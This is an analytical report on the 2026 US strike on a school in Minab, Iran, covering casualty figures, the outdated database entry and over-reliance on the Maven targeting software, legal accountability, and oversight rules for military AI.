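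The type of missile points strongly to the United States, the only country in the war known to have Tomahawks. President Trump suggested in March that Iran might have fired one, but offered no evidence. According to Airwars, the US military had not formally admitted causing the deaths by June, and would say only that the attack "correlated" with its strikes on the IRGC base.

Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that UN experts concluded the school building was the intended point of impact. This fits the accounts of a false database entry and makes a missile malfunction unlikely. A Tomahawk flies to coordinates that staff have given it, so the crew that fires it normally cannot see the building. Someone else had to make any final check of who was inside, and no public account describes such a check.

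Estimates of the number of dead fell as investigators identified the bodies. In March, *Pentagon Report* (Turse, 2026) gave a toll of at least 175. The Iranian authorities initially announced 168 deaths, according to *Amnesty's research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (Amnesty International, 2026). The Iranian judiciary's news agency initially reported at least 110 schoolchildren among the dead, but its figures of 66 boys and 54 girls add up to 120.

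| Count | Killed | Children |
|---|---|---|
| Iranian state media, March (The Philadelphia Inquirer) | at least 175 | no exact figure |
| Iranian authorities, March (Amnesty International) | 168 | at least 110 |
| Minab prosecutor, April (Airwars) | 156 | 120 pupils |
| Los Angeles Times, June | nearly 200 | about 120 |
| UN mission, September (EconoTimes) | 157 | 123 |
| Airwars, October | at least 157 | 123 |

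The best current figure is about 157 dead, including 123 children. Airwars used dozens of sources to identify 157 victims by name. The local prosecutor reached nearly the same total after DNA tests, although that count includes the unborn child of a pregnant victim. The early totals may have been too high because of the condition of the remains. An Iranian official said rescuers could not at first identify about 40% of the bodies.

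The last step in the targeting cycle is to assess what a strike did. Some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the United States was responsible, according to Bloomberg sources cited by Hindustan Times. The military then delayed an intelligence review connected with the strike, according to a July CNN report repeated in The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. A quick review could have protected people elsewhere in Iran, because once staff knew that one IRGC label was years out of date, they could have suspended attacks on other fixed sites with equally old records. It is not publicly known whether they did.

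### Why the account changed between March and September

The first official explanation, reported by The New York Times on 11 March, was human error. According to the newspaper, a preliminary inquiry had found the United States responsible, and Central Command officers had created the coordinates from outdated DIA data. Officials told the newspaper that AI was an unlikely cause. A week later, former military officials and others who knew about parts of the campaign gave Semafor much the same account. Semafor concluded that the early speculation about AI was wrong.

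By September, officials involved in the inquiry were describing a "cascade of preventable failures" to Bloomberg. They still cited the old data, but added the rushed preparation, the cuts to civilian-protection staff and too much reliance on AI.

These accounts overlap more than the headlines suggest. Semafor's sources mostly explained how people had created a false record. Bloomberg's sources also explained why nobody caught it before the strike, and relying too heavily on software is a human failing too. The accounts conflict over whether the software mattered. In March, officials treated Maven as largely irrelevant, but in September they described staff who trusted its recommendations too much and expected it to find errors it was missing.

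The September account deserves more weight. Its sources had worked on the inquiry, whose report went to Central Command for review in April, after the Semafor article appeared. Semafor's sources knew only parts of the campaign, and some were describing how targeting normally works. Both groups may also have had reasons to favour their version. In March the Pentagon was making Maven a permanent programme and had good reason not to want it blamed for the deaths of more than 100 children. By September, blaming software and staff cuts could draw attention away from the officers who had approved the target.

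The September account also leaves out how much each failure contributed. As officials describe the error, it could not have happened without the old record, and the other failures made it harder to catch. Without Maven, staff could still have taken the same entry from the database and bombed the same building. They would probably have prepared fewer targets in those few days, and nobody knows whether the school would have been among them.

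### Would a full civilian-harm team have caught it?

The cuts reduced Central Command's civilian-harm team from ten people to one. To prevent the strike, a larger team would have had to look at the site, recognise the school and persuade the command to remove it from the list. The chance of all this happening is:

chance of preventing the strike = a × r × s

Here a is the chance that the team examines the site, r is the chance that it recognises the school once it looks, and s is the chance that the command then removes the target.

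The evidence suggests that r was high. The school was visible in commercial images, had a website and appeared in Iranian business listings. Civilian-harm staff were also less likely to be misled by the label, because their work started from places like schools. The chance of removal, s, was probably high as well, since Semafor's military experts said a target identified as a school would have come off the list. Suppose that r and s were both 90%. If the team had an 80% chance of examining the site, it would have had about a 65% chance of preventing the strike. If it had only a 10% chance of examining the site, its chance of preventing the strike would have been about 8%. These percentages are guesses, but they show that the chance of preventing the strike depends mostly on whether the team would have examined the site.

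More people would have helped with a quick search of maps and recent images. At five minutes for each of 1,000 targets, ten people could finish in a little over eight hours. One person working 12 hours a day would need a week, which is probably longer than the final preparations allowed, but that person could have done it if given the list a month earlier.

Restoring the team of 2024 would not have guaranteed that anyone checked this school. The strongest evidence is that the false entry also survived before the cuts. Staff reviewed the building several times after 2019 without correcting the record, and nobody has publicly shown that the ten-person team ever examined Minab. Former staff said they mapped civilian sites once a command had orders to plan a campaign, so they may never have reached a provincial city in a country the United States was not yet preparing to attack.

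It is also unclear how much authority the team had. If decisions about its role kept it away from the target list, as Bloomberg's account suggests, nine more people might have been kept away too. A full team would probably have found the school if it had seen the whole list and been able to hold a target until someone answered its questions, but probably not if it had been outside the planning process.

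Removing the school from the list would still have left the children in danger, because American missiles hit the base less than 100 yards away that morning. The strike came on a Saturday, when Iran's school week begins. Planners who knew about the school would have had a reason to attack the base at another time, such as at night, when the classrooms would have been empty.

Software that compares targets with public maps might have found the school more cheaply than ten specialists could. The Los Angeles Times reported that the Pentagon introduced a similar AI project in June 2026, four months after the strike. The 2019 analyst had already found the anomaly without such software, but nobody who saw the analyst's remark got the database entry changed.

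## Who answers for a wrongful strike

Many people handled the target record for the school in Minab, and most of them could plausibly say that checking it was somebody else's job. Whether any of them has to answer for the deaths depends on the kind of blame. A state breaks the law of war if its forces fail to take feasible precautions, even if nobody meant harm. A person commits a war crime only if they act with a guilty state of mind. Someone who was merely careless may face military discipline or lose their job, but often they face no penalty.

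### Why an honest mistake is rarely a crime

The Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court, makes it a crime to intentionally direct an attack against a civilian object. The people who attacked the school meant to hit that building but, as far as anyone has shown, thought it was military. Just Security argues that an error of this kind falls well short of the crime. Article 32 supports this, since it excludes guilt when a mistake of fact means the accused lacked the required intent.

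American law leads to much the same result. The federal war crimes statute covers soldiers and civilians, but it punishes murder and the intentional infliction of serious injury, and it exempts collateral damage and deaths from a lawful attack. Central Command investigated the 2015 attack on the hospital in Kunduz, which killed 42 people, and found that some of those involved had broken the law of war. But it did not call the attack a war crime, because nobody had intended to hit a hospital. The military disciplined 16 people and charged none of them with a crime.

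The rule makes sense because soldiers have to act on incomplete information, and if every error could lead to prison, they would have a strong motive to hide errors. But it also means that an officer who barely looked at a target is as safe from a war crimes charge as one who checked it carefully, provided both believed the target was military.

Recklessness means being aware of a substantial risk and going ahead anyway. It is more serious than negligence, which is failing to notice a risk one should have noticed, and less serious than intention. Courts have not settled whether recklessness is enough for a war crime. In its 2003 judgment on General Stanislav Galić's campaign against civilians in Sarajevo, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that "wilfully" attacking civilians includes doing so recklessly. The Rome Statute's general rule requires intent and knowledge, and according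 to Just Security, even gross negligence does not meet that standard.

Large target lists make the recklessness standard hard to apply. Suppose a commander approves 1,000 targets, knowing that about 1% of such records are wrong. The chance that all 1,000 are right is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about one in 23,000, so the commander can be practically certain that at least one is wrong. But the risk for any single building is only 1%, and a court judging one strike might not call that substantial. The case for recklessness would be much stronger if the commander approved a target that carried a specific warning, knowing that one in five records with such warnings had turned out to be wrong.

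The alleged alerts about outdated intelligence matter because they could be evidence of recklessness. According to The Jerusalem Post, CNN's sources said that senior commanders ignored the warnings for "expediency". The case for recklessness would be fairly strong if one of those warnings concerned the Minab site and an officer read it, but weak if it was a general notice about old records.

### The commander who approved the strike

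International law can hold commanders responsible for crimes by their subordinates. Just Security writes that a commander must have known of the violation or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated it, but that is the Rome Statute's test for civilian superiors. Military commanders are also liable if they "should have known". The difference may not matter here, since this kind of liability requires a subordinate to have committed a crime. If every analyst and planner made an honest mistake, their commander isn't liable on this basis. The International Criminal Court would also struggle to get jurisdiction. Neither the United States nor Iran has joined it, and if Iran accepted its jurisdiction now, Iranian officials could face prosecution too.

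According to Just Security, a more realistic route is to prosecute under Article 92 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice, which punishes dereliction of duty. A prosecutor would have to prove that the officer had a duty, knew or should have known about it, and wilfully or negligently failed to perform it. The prosecutor would not have to prove that the officer intended to hit a civilian building.

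The difficulty is identifying a duty that the officer breached. Formal vetting was optional, and a review by civilian-harm staff was routine but not mandatory, according to the Los Angeles Times. An officer who skipped only optional checks has an obvious defence, so a prosecutor would want an order or regulation that required this officer to confirm that the record was current. Just Security also notes that a legal review based on the old label would not have exposed the error, and treats this as a sign of systemic failure. A more senior commander normally decides whether such a case goes to a court-martial, and that commander may have set the deadline that rushed the work.

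Just Security calls on investigators to establish whether anyone saw the result of the first hit before the next missile struck. If someone recognised that the building was a school and could still have stopped the next missile, the duty to call off the attack applied, and an honest mistake would no longer explain that hit. There is no public evidence that this happened.

### The analyst

Analysts in uniform can also be charged with dereliction under Article 92. The article covers only service members, but an agency can reprimand, suspend or dismiss its civilian analysts. Either case requires showing that the analyst was responsible for correcting that particular record, which is difficult because responsibility is divided between the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) and Central Command. Military law also generally allows only five years to bring charges, so the limit for any neglect in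 2019 would have passed in 2024.

Agencies can punish people for a wrongful strike when they choose to. In 2000 the CIA dismissed one officer and reprimanded six others over the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade.

An investigator would do better to find out who else read the 2019 remark about the school, and whether any of them had the authority to change the database, than to start with the analyst who wrote it. The analyst might have pushed harder, but is one of the few people known to have noticed the change and put it in writing. Punishing the analyst would teach others to keep their doubts out of the record.

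### The officials who set the pace and cut the staff

The rushed preparation and the loss of most civilian-harm specialists probably made mistakes more likely across the campaign. The decisions that led to them are also the hardest to prosecute. Military law does not apply to civilian officials. The federal war crimes statute does, but wanting a fast campaign or a smaller staff is very different from intending to kill schoolchildren. A prosecutor would also have to connect a general policy to one strike, and even a full civilian-harm team might never have looked at Minab.

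Officials told Bloomberg of a decision to leave the civilian-harm staff out of planning. Responsibility for that decision is easier to assign than responsibility for the cuts, because somebody must have decided whom to invite to the planning meetings, whereas a staff shortage can build up through dozens of budget lines.

Officials may also have broken the law that requires the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence. The Intercept reports that in July 2026 Senator Elizabeth Warren and nine other Democratic lawmakers told Hegseth that the administration had defunded and impeded civilian protection, "potentially in violation of federal law". If the lawmakers are right, officials failed to carry out a duty that Congress gave them, which could justify hearings or new conditions on spending but would not make anyone criminally responsible for the deaths.

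Officials also have some protection from prosecution in practice. The Justice Department, part of the same administration, decides whether to bring a case, and the war crimes statute lets the secretaries of defense and state give the department their views. The president can pardon anyone charged under federal or military law. In 2019 Trump pardoned an Army officer serving a sentence for murder committed in Afghanistan and another awaiting trial for murder. Senior officials therefore answer for such decisions mainly to Congress and voters, who can judge them only if they know what happened.

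### The vendor

Palantir denies responsibility for the data in Maven, and its contracts seem to support that position. Two people familiar with the contracts told Bloomberg that the government is primarily responsible for the quality of the information. They added that people who use such tools often come to understand them differently from how the contract describes them.

Palantir employs several former senior military officials. Some hold high-level clearances at Central Command's headquarters in Tampa, where they keep Maven running. If they heard officers say that Maven would catch old records and did not correct the officers, Palantir would share responsibility for the misunderstanding. No public evidence settles whether this happened.

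Opinio Juris' *The Iranian School Strike* (2026) contrasts military AI with self-driving cars. Regulators and courts give private companies strong reasons to make cars safe, whereas the victims of a military system have much less power over its maker. For example, after the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf in 1988, relatives of the passengers sued the United States and companies that helped build the ship's Aegis combat system. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court rejected both sets of claims because the deaths arose from combat.

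Contractors have another defence, from the Supreme Court's decision in *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988). A supplier of military equipment is not liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier warned the government of dangers known to the supplier but not to the government. The last condition could weaken the defence of a company that knew users were relying on a check its software didn't perform. Courts have since disagreed about how far these protections go, especially when a contractor has broken its contract.

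The government itself could enforce its contract with a supplier, or sue for fraud if the company had misrepresented its product. The Pentagon has little reason to do either, because it has built its operations around Maven and would have to explain why its own staff misunderstood the software.

### The state

A state can be responsible for a wrongful strike even if no individual is guilty. Under rules the UN's International Law Commission set out in 2001, a state is responsible when its conduct, including that of its armed forces, breaches one of its obligations. The 1907 Hague Convention on land war, which the United States has joined, also makes a state that violates its rules liable to pay compensation.

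An analyst knew in 2019 that the Minab site had changed but didn't approve the attack. Whoever approved it apparently did not know about the change. A criminal court cannot convict either person by combining one's knowledge with the other's decision. But both worked for the United States, so it is fair to ask whether the country as a whole had reasonable grounds to believe that the building was military. It is hard to see how it did, since its own files contained a remark to the contrary. Human Rights Watch argued in March that the use of outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions.

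Common Dreams reports that Amnesty International wants full reparation for the families, including restitution, rehabilitation and compensation. The families have no easy way to get it. American courts generally refuse claims against the government over combat, and the International Court of Justice can hear a case only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction. Iran sued there over the 1988 airliner under a treaty on aviation safety, but no equivalent treaty obviously covers a strike on a school. The United States settled the airliner case in 1996 and paid $61.8 million for the victims' families without admitting liability.

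Washington could still pay voluntarily, as it did after Belgrade and Kunduz, but it would first have to acknowledge the strike. As recently as July, Trump told Fox News he doubted that anyone would ever be able to explain it, the Los Angeles Times reports.

### The UN mission's finding

On 17 September 2026 the UN's Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran reported reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack in both Minab and the city of Lamerd, where a strike on the same day as the one in Minab killed 22 civilians. The mission found that the failure to update the targeting database and confirm the school's status went beyond negligence. According to its report, as quoted in The Business Times' *UN mission cites possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, the United States had been "aware of a substantial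 risk of striking a civilian object" and had acted recklessly.

The mission drew its evidence of this recklessness partly from statements in which Trump and Hegseth dismissed practices for avoiding civilian harm, according to Truthout's *UN Inquiry Finds US Strike on Minab, Iran, That Killed 123 Children*. Such statements are some evidence of the priorities of the people in charge, but weak evidence of what anyone knew about one building in Minab. The mission also attributes awareness to "the US", but only people can have the state of mind that a war crime requires.

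The choice of crime is also awkward. An attack is usually indiscriminate because the attacker does not aim at a specific military target or uses a weapon too inaccurate to hit one. In Minab, by the mission's own account, precise missiles hit the building they were meant to hit. The legal blog Opinio Juris published a criticism of the mission's reasoning within two days, *The Iran IIFFM’s Unconvincing War Crimes Analysis* (2026). Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission’s Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, thought the mission could have said more to make a convincing case.

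The finding that the target was not properly verified is much better supported than the finding of a crime. The mission's chair, Sara Hossain, told the Human Rights Council that its report drew on 73 witnesses, satellite images, video and 75 documents from the Iranian government, according to UN Geneva's *HRC 63- Human Rights in Iran* (2026). That evidence also had to cover Iran's killing of protesters. The mission could not enter Iran, and the United States did not answer its requests. Only American files can show whether anyone in the targeting chain knew about the risk.

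The White House did not address the details. A spokeswoman, Anna Kelly, said that the Human Rights Council had "accomplished nothing for human rights" and that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict. According to the Indian news site DT Next, the State Department said, "we do not give credibility to findings in this report", and accused the council of anti-American rhetoric and of appeasing repressive governments. The same report accused Iran's government of crimes against humanity, so the charge of appeasement fits this mission badly. The Pentagon said only that its own investigation was continuing.

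The mission cannot prosecute anyone, though national or international courts could use its findings. In *The Limits of the Law of Armed Conflict*, Trumbull (2026) argues that this law is not suited to giving the public the immediate clarity it wants after an attack kills civilians. It does take time to decide whether a person is guilty, but a government does not need a verdict to confirm that its missile hit a school.

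### Do learning machines leave nobody responsible?

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), written long before Maven, the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that people are responsible only for what they can control, and that they cannot control a machine whose behaviour they cannot predict. The maker or operator of an ordinary machine can usually predict what it will do. But a machine that keeps learning may act in ways neither could have foreseen, and then it would be unfair to blame either of them. Matthias thought society would have to either give up such machines, which seemed unrealistic, or accept the gap in responsibility.

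Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to war in *Killer Robots* (2007). He held that a war can be just only if somebody can fairly answer for the deaths in it. He argued that programmers can't fairly answer for choices they couldn't predict, especially if they warned the buyer that the weapon might attack the wrong targets. A commander can't fairly answer for a target the weapon chose by itself. Punishing the machine is pointless because it can't suffer. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons would be wrong.

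The usual reply is that commanders answer for the tools they decide to use. In *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (2019), Johannes Himmelreich argues that commanders do have control over an autonomous weapon, since it would do no harm if they had not deployed it. On this view, a weapon's unpredictability is a reason to blame the commander more, just as an officer who sends untrained soldiers into a crowded town cannot excuse the result by saying that nobody knew what they would do.

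This reply is convincing when the commander knows that the tool is unpredictable. It is less convincing if testers wrongly certified the tool as reliable, or if no testers were left to examine it. In those cases, some of the blame shifts to the people who certified the tool or ordered its use without a test.

Minab is a poor example of the gap that Matthias described. People, not a learning machine, entered the false label in a database, and other people could have checked it against a photograph. Maven may have ranked the site highly for reasons that nobody can reconstruct, but an officer can find out whether a building is a school without understanding the ranking. Matthias's argument would apply better to a person whom software marked as a fighter because of thousands of small patterns in phone data, since a reviewer may have no simple fact to check. Even then, the officer could refuse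 to attack on that basis.

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish argues that human operators can also get too much blame when an automated system fails, even though they had little control. Elish compares them to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The operators absorb the blame, which protects the system and the organisation behind it. Elish's examples include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 and the crash of Air France flight 447 in 2009.

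Officials give assurances that a human always makes the final decision, but that human is also the person most likely to be blamed for an error they could hardly have caught. An officer with 40 seconds for each target, an old photograph and a superior waiting for the list could hardly have recognized that the target was a school. The officer may still be partly to blame, since they might have been able to refuse or to report that the checks had become meaningless. But it would be unjust to punish the officer and not the people who set the time limit.

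### The gap that staff cuts leave

Staff cuts may leave nobody whose job is to find out that a wrongful strike happened, even if plenty of people deserve blame for it and written regulations make their duties clear. This is a different problem from the one Matthias and Sparrow described.

Admiral Cooper told Congress in May 2026 that Central Command was aware of "one active civilian casualty investigation from the 13,629 munitions" it had used against Iran. The number of munitions is a poor comparison, since most presumably killed no civilians and several may have hit the same target. "Active" might also leave out cases that staff had already closed. Airwars offers a better comparison, because it has recorded hundreds of incidents in Iran in which civilians were reportedly harmed. Even if there were only 200, and most turned out to be false or to involve Israeli strikes, one investigation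 would be very few.

The one active investigation was probably the inquiry into Minab. If so, Central Command had no open investigation into the 22 deaths in Lamerd. The command had denied in March that it launched any strikes into the city on the day of the deaths. The UN mission blamed the United States, largely because the weapon was a new missile that no other country in the war is known to have. One of them must be wrong, and the US military should be able to settle the question without difficulty because it knows where it fired its missiles.

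Reports from outside the military have trouble reaching anyone who can act on them. The Pentagon directed Airwars's evidence on Venezuela to the Center of Excellence because Southern Command could not take it, but officials told The Intercept that the Center's staff are not allowed to investigate major incidents, including Minab. The military still has a duty to investigate. Just Security points out that a standing instruction from the Joint Chiefs requires staff to report and investigate possible violations whenever there is a credible allegation. But if no one at a command reads the reports, the command may never learn of the allegation.

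Some philosophers would say that there is no gap in responsibility here, because a commander who attacks without enough people to check the targets is to blame for that decision, and so are the officials who removed those people. This seems right as a moral judgement, but it does little for a family in Lamerd if no investigator ever establishes who the commander was or what that commander knew.

A better objection is that the cuts didn't cause the Pentagon's silence about Minab. It assigned a general and enough staff to a full inquiry, but its leaders kept the results secret. The military was also slow to admit mistakes when it had more specialists, as its record in Somalia shows, and it punished nobody for the 2021 Kabul drone strike. The cuts therefore matter most for smaller incidents, in which two or three people die in a place few journalists can visit. Public outcry can force the military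 to investigate 157 deaths, but ordinary cases depend on staff whose job is to investigate them.

Cutting these staff can also make it harder to punish anyone for later wrongful strikes. Recklessness requires awareness of a risk, and civilian-harm specialists used to make commanders aware by telling them which records were old and which earlier strikes had gone wrong. Without them, a commander can more often say truthfully that nobody mentioned a problem. American courts treat wilful blindness, or deliberately avoiding confirmation of a fact one strongly suspects, as equivalent to knowledge. But a prosecutor would have to prove that an official cut the staff to avoid knowing, when the official could plausibly have done it to save money.

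### What became of the Minab inquiries

After a notable strike, analysts normally assess the damage in three phases. In the third, DIA analysts usually review all the available intelligence to establish what happened. Staff finished the first two phases within a week of the attack on Minab. Commanders had still not ordered the third in early July, according to CNN's sources, as reported by The Jerusalem Post.

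One of those sources said the review could not run alongside the independent investigation, and another pointed to politics. After the American strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, DIA carried out a third-phase assessment without waiting for a request, and its leaked conclusions contradicted Trump's claim that the sites had been "obliterated". Hegseth later fired the agency's director, Lieutenant General Jeffrey Kruse. Whatever the reason for the firing, it gave the agency's staff cause to wait for instructions before starting another assessment.

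The independent investigation began in March under a general from outside Central Command. Lawfare reports that an unnamed official told NPR it would determine "how this mistake happened". Calling it a mistake assumes that nobody knew about the risk, but whether anyone did is one of the questions an investigator should ask. Central Command received the general's findings in April and restricted them to a few officers, although commanders who were still attacking Iran could have used the witnesses' accounts.

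Investigators have good reasons to protect witness statements, especially if someone may face charges, but they can still disclose what caused an error. After a serious aircraft accident, the US Air Force normally runs two separate investigations. The first is a safety investigation, and commanders may not use its confidential testimony for discipline. The second is a legal investigation that produces a public report. A similar arrangement for wrongful strikes would let a command warn others about old database entries within days and leave the question of blame for later.

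Cooper promised Congress transparency in May. Two months later the Pentagon had published nothing, and lawmakers demanded the findings, as Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*. In October, advisers to Hegseth told staff that the report would stay unpublished at least until after the midterm elections on 3 November, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg story. By early December there was no sign of its release.

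The Pentagon has been slow to account for American deaths too. An Iranian drone killed six US soldiers in Kuwait the day after the Minab strike, and details of the Army's findings emerged only nine months later, through an unnamed official. The investigation recommended no discipline. According to The Times of Israel's *US Army probe finds Iranian drone that killed 6 soldiers in Kuwait*, the official explained that it had looked for facts, and that looking for wrongdoing would have required a different kind of inquiry. The Minab report could also recommend no punishment. If it does, the first thing to check is whether the general had orders to look for misconduct.

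### What the new Congress could compel

Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027. Until then, they can ask for the Minab report only by letter or with Republican help. After that, their committee chairs will be able to subpoena the report and its exhibits, Palantir's contracts and training material, and the people who planned the attack. Classification alone would not justify refusing, because the armed services and intelligence committees routinely handle secret material.

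The administration could still resist. Congress can hold an official in contempt, but the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute, and lawsuits are slow. The House subpoenaed Don McGahn, a former White House counsel, in April 2019 and did not hear his testimony until June 2021, under a different president.

Congress may get results faster by putting conditions on funding. In December 2025 it withheld a quarter of Hegseth's travel budget until the Pentagon handed over unedited video of its attacks on boats. Legislators could attach similar conditions to funds for Maven, or require commands to keep enough staff to receive and investigate reports of civilian harm. Trump could veto such a bill, but he would also lose the money in it. The Senate can also penalize an officer without proof of a crime by refusing to confirm a promotion.

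Some witnesses may refuse to testify for fear of prosecution. A committee can compel them to speak by obtaining limited immunity, which prevents prosecutors from using the testimony against them. Congress did this with Oliver North in the Iran-Contra affair of the 1980s, and an appeals court later set aside his convictions because the testimony might have influenced the trial. Legislators may therefore have to choose between learning quickly what an officer knew about the school and preserving the chance to convict that officer.

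## How to judge whether review was adequate

One workable standard for a committee that has obtained the file on a strike is that review was adequate if the reviewers had a realistic chance of catching a wrong target, given the evidence they could have obtained in the time available. The result of the strike doesn't settle this, because a command can check carefully and still hit a school, or check carelessly for months without hitting a wrong target. Existing rules give the committee some help, but most of them cover weapons or what happens after an attack.

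### What Directive 3000.09 covers

The Department of Defense's main policy on AI and lethal force is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems to be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The systems also need realistic testing, controls that trained operators can readily understand, and data sources that staff can audit. Many autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before development and again before use. Those officials must verify that someone will monitor the system's data inputs for changes, a check that would also suit a targeting database.

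Very little of this applies to Maven, because the directive excludes systems that are not weapon systems. Rosen and Anderson-Samways conclude that it does not cover software that analyses intelligence, recommends targets or ranks courses of action. A lawyer could argue that Maven is covered, because the directive counts a weapon as semi-autonomous if it uses autonomy to identify possible targets, point them out to an operator or rank them, and Maven can send fire orders straight to a battery. Even then, the senior review would not apply, since semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from it. The main gain would be the duties to test the system and make its data auditable.

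In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump ordered Hegseth on 5 June 2026 to update the directive within 90 days. The deadline was 3 September, and no updated version seems to be public. The memorandum requires testing and says that AI can help minimise harm to civilians, but its passage on accountability concerns free speech, surveillance and Americans' civil liberties, so it is little help to someone investigating a strike abroad.

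Britain uses a similar phrase, "appropriate human oversight", in a policy from November 2024, according to The Cove, an Australian Army website for professional education. The British policy applies to military AI in general, so it covers decision-support software. In both countries, though, an inspector still has to work out how much checking was "appropriate".

### The 2026 doctrine on supervising AI

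The Pentagon's targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, addresses software recommendations. It is unclassified but unreleased, and the best public account is NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, by Bloomberg reporters who reviewed the doctrine. Under the doctrine, the military "must exercise caution to avoid over-reliance on AI output without human oversight". Commanders remain responsible for following the law of war and the rules of engagement, whatever automated tool they use. The doctrine also calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines on AI-enhanced decisions but does not provide any.

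A chapter on the future describes a change from systems in which a person initiates each action to ones "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". That would make errors of omission more dangerous, because a strike would go ahead if the monitor did nothing, whereas a strike that needs approval would not. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. That can be true of current systems without contradicting the chapter, which concerns later ones.

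An inspector should examine both the final approval of a strike and the earlier choices about data and categories. At the congressional hearing in Washington on 16 September 2026, critics warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can authenticate it, as Oliverio reports. *Synthesized Command & Control* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) argues that asking a person to approve or veto a particular strike is the wrong way to keep control of AI, because the process has gone too far by then. The earlier choices do matter more, but a late veto can still save lives if the person has a recent photograph and the authority to stop the strike.

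### Duties to record and answer for harm

American law is more specific about what must happen after a strike. A 2018 provision, attached to section 134 of Title 10 of the US Code, requires a senior civilian official to oversee policy on civilian casualties. That official must set common standards for recording strikes and investigating allegations, and give the public a way to submit them. Section 184 requires the secretary of defense to operate the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, whose tasks include standardising reports, keeping a repository of civilian-harm information and turning lessons into training and doctrine.

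Instruction 3000.17, from December 2023, turns these duties into procedures for the commands. Staff must consider reports from inside and outside the military and assess whether an American operation more likely than not harmed civilians. The inspector general has found that the department is not meeting many of these requirements. None of the rules sets a minimum number of reviewers or lets civilian-harm staff block a target, so a command could follow all three and still spend only seconds reviewing each target.

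Congress may close part of the gap. Foreign Policy In Focus reports that the House Armed Services Committee's defence bill for 2027 would extend the Pentagon's AI policy to systems that materially influence target development, the choice of weapons and engagement recommendations. That would remove the main excuse for leaving Maven out. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reports that the House passed its bill on 22 July by 219 votes to 206, with a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities. The programme will help only if it defines an AI incident broadly enough. Otherwise, the Pentagon could classify a false label that Maven copied from an old database as a data error and exclude it.

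Nothing becomes law until the two chambers agree, and a vote to begin Senate debate failed in July. The Senate committee's version, described in MeriTalk's *Senate Armed Services Committee Advances FY 2027 NDAA With Acquisition, Cyber Reforms*, has different priorities. It would authorise a separate command for autonomous systems and direct the Pentagon to deploy AI agents across the department.

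International talks are unlikely to help soon. Governments have discussed lethal autonomous weapons at the UN in Geneva since 2014 but have not agreed on a treaty. The forum works by consensus, so a single state can block a text. Its group of experts was due to report to a review conference in November 2026. UN Secretary-General António Guterres wants a ban on these weapons, which he calls "morally repugnant", but even a complete ban would not affect Maven as long as a person approved each target.

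### What a missing record implies

Since the rules don't define an adequate review, an outside judge has to rely on questions and records. Some records will be missing, which may mean that nobody did the check, that somebody did it without writing it down, or that the Pentagon is withholding the record. The judge should first find out whether anything is being withheld, by asking for an index of the file and a written statement of what the Pentagon has held back.

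How much the absence proves then depends on the command's habits. Let b be the judge's estimate, before looking, of the chance that staff did the check, and k the share of such checks that this command normally records. If there is no record, then:

chance that staff did the check = b(1 − k) ÷ (b(1 − k) + 1 − b)

Suppose the judge initially puts the chance that someone did a particular check at 50%, then finds no record of it. If the command records 95% of the checks it does, the chance falls to about 5%. If it records 40%, the chance falls only to about 38%. The judge can estimate the recording rate by interviewing staff about other targets from the same week and comparing their answers with the files. A command that rarely records its checks shouldn't benefit from the resulting doubt, because its own record-keeping caused it.

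Whoever judges the review should also examine a random sample of ordinary files, as well as the file for the strike that went wrong. Almost any file looks suspicious once people know that children died, and the sample shows whether the fault was unusual. Sixty files are enough for a useful test, because if 5% of all the files had a serious fault, the chance of finding none in 60 would be less than 5%.

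### How old is the evidence behind this target?

The target folder should give the date of the latest image and the date when someone last confirmed what the place was used for. How old this information can be depends on the target. A launcher's position may be out of date within an hour, while a photograph of a remote bunker may stay accurate for a year.

If 2% of listed buildings change use each year, about 20 of 1,000 entries will be wrong after one year without an update, and about 130 after seven. The 2% is an illustration, but a command could measure the real rate by rechecking a few hundred old entries.

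If the folder gives no date for the evidence, the judge should treat that evidence as unconfirmed. Satellite images come with a date, so a missing one usually means that somebody left it out when copying the image or never looked for it. For a fixed building on a list prepared months ahead, the missing date can be enough to find the review inadequate, since getting a new image was feasible.

### Did a second source confirm it?

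The vetting replies and the list of sources should show whether review was adequate. According to the new doctrine, as reported by NDTV, AI can quickly compare data from several platforms to corroborate it. This is useful when the platforms observed the place separately, so whoever judges the review needs to know each source's origin as well as its name. If the file doesn't give the origins, all the sources should count as one.

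Vetting is optional, so missing vetting replies do not prove a breach. But someone chose to skip it, and whoever is judging the review should ask who did so and why. Skipping it was reasonable if troops were under fire and staff had only twelve minutes, but not if the only reason was that the site had always been on the list.

### Who reviewed it, for how long, and could they refuse?

Duty rosters show who was working that day, and login records show how long someone had the file open. That time is only a rough guide, since a reviewer may have printed the file or discussed it in a meeting. But if an officer opened 90 files in half an hour, the command needs to explain what the review consisted of.

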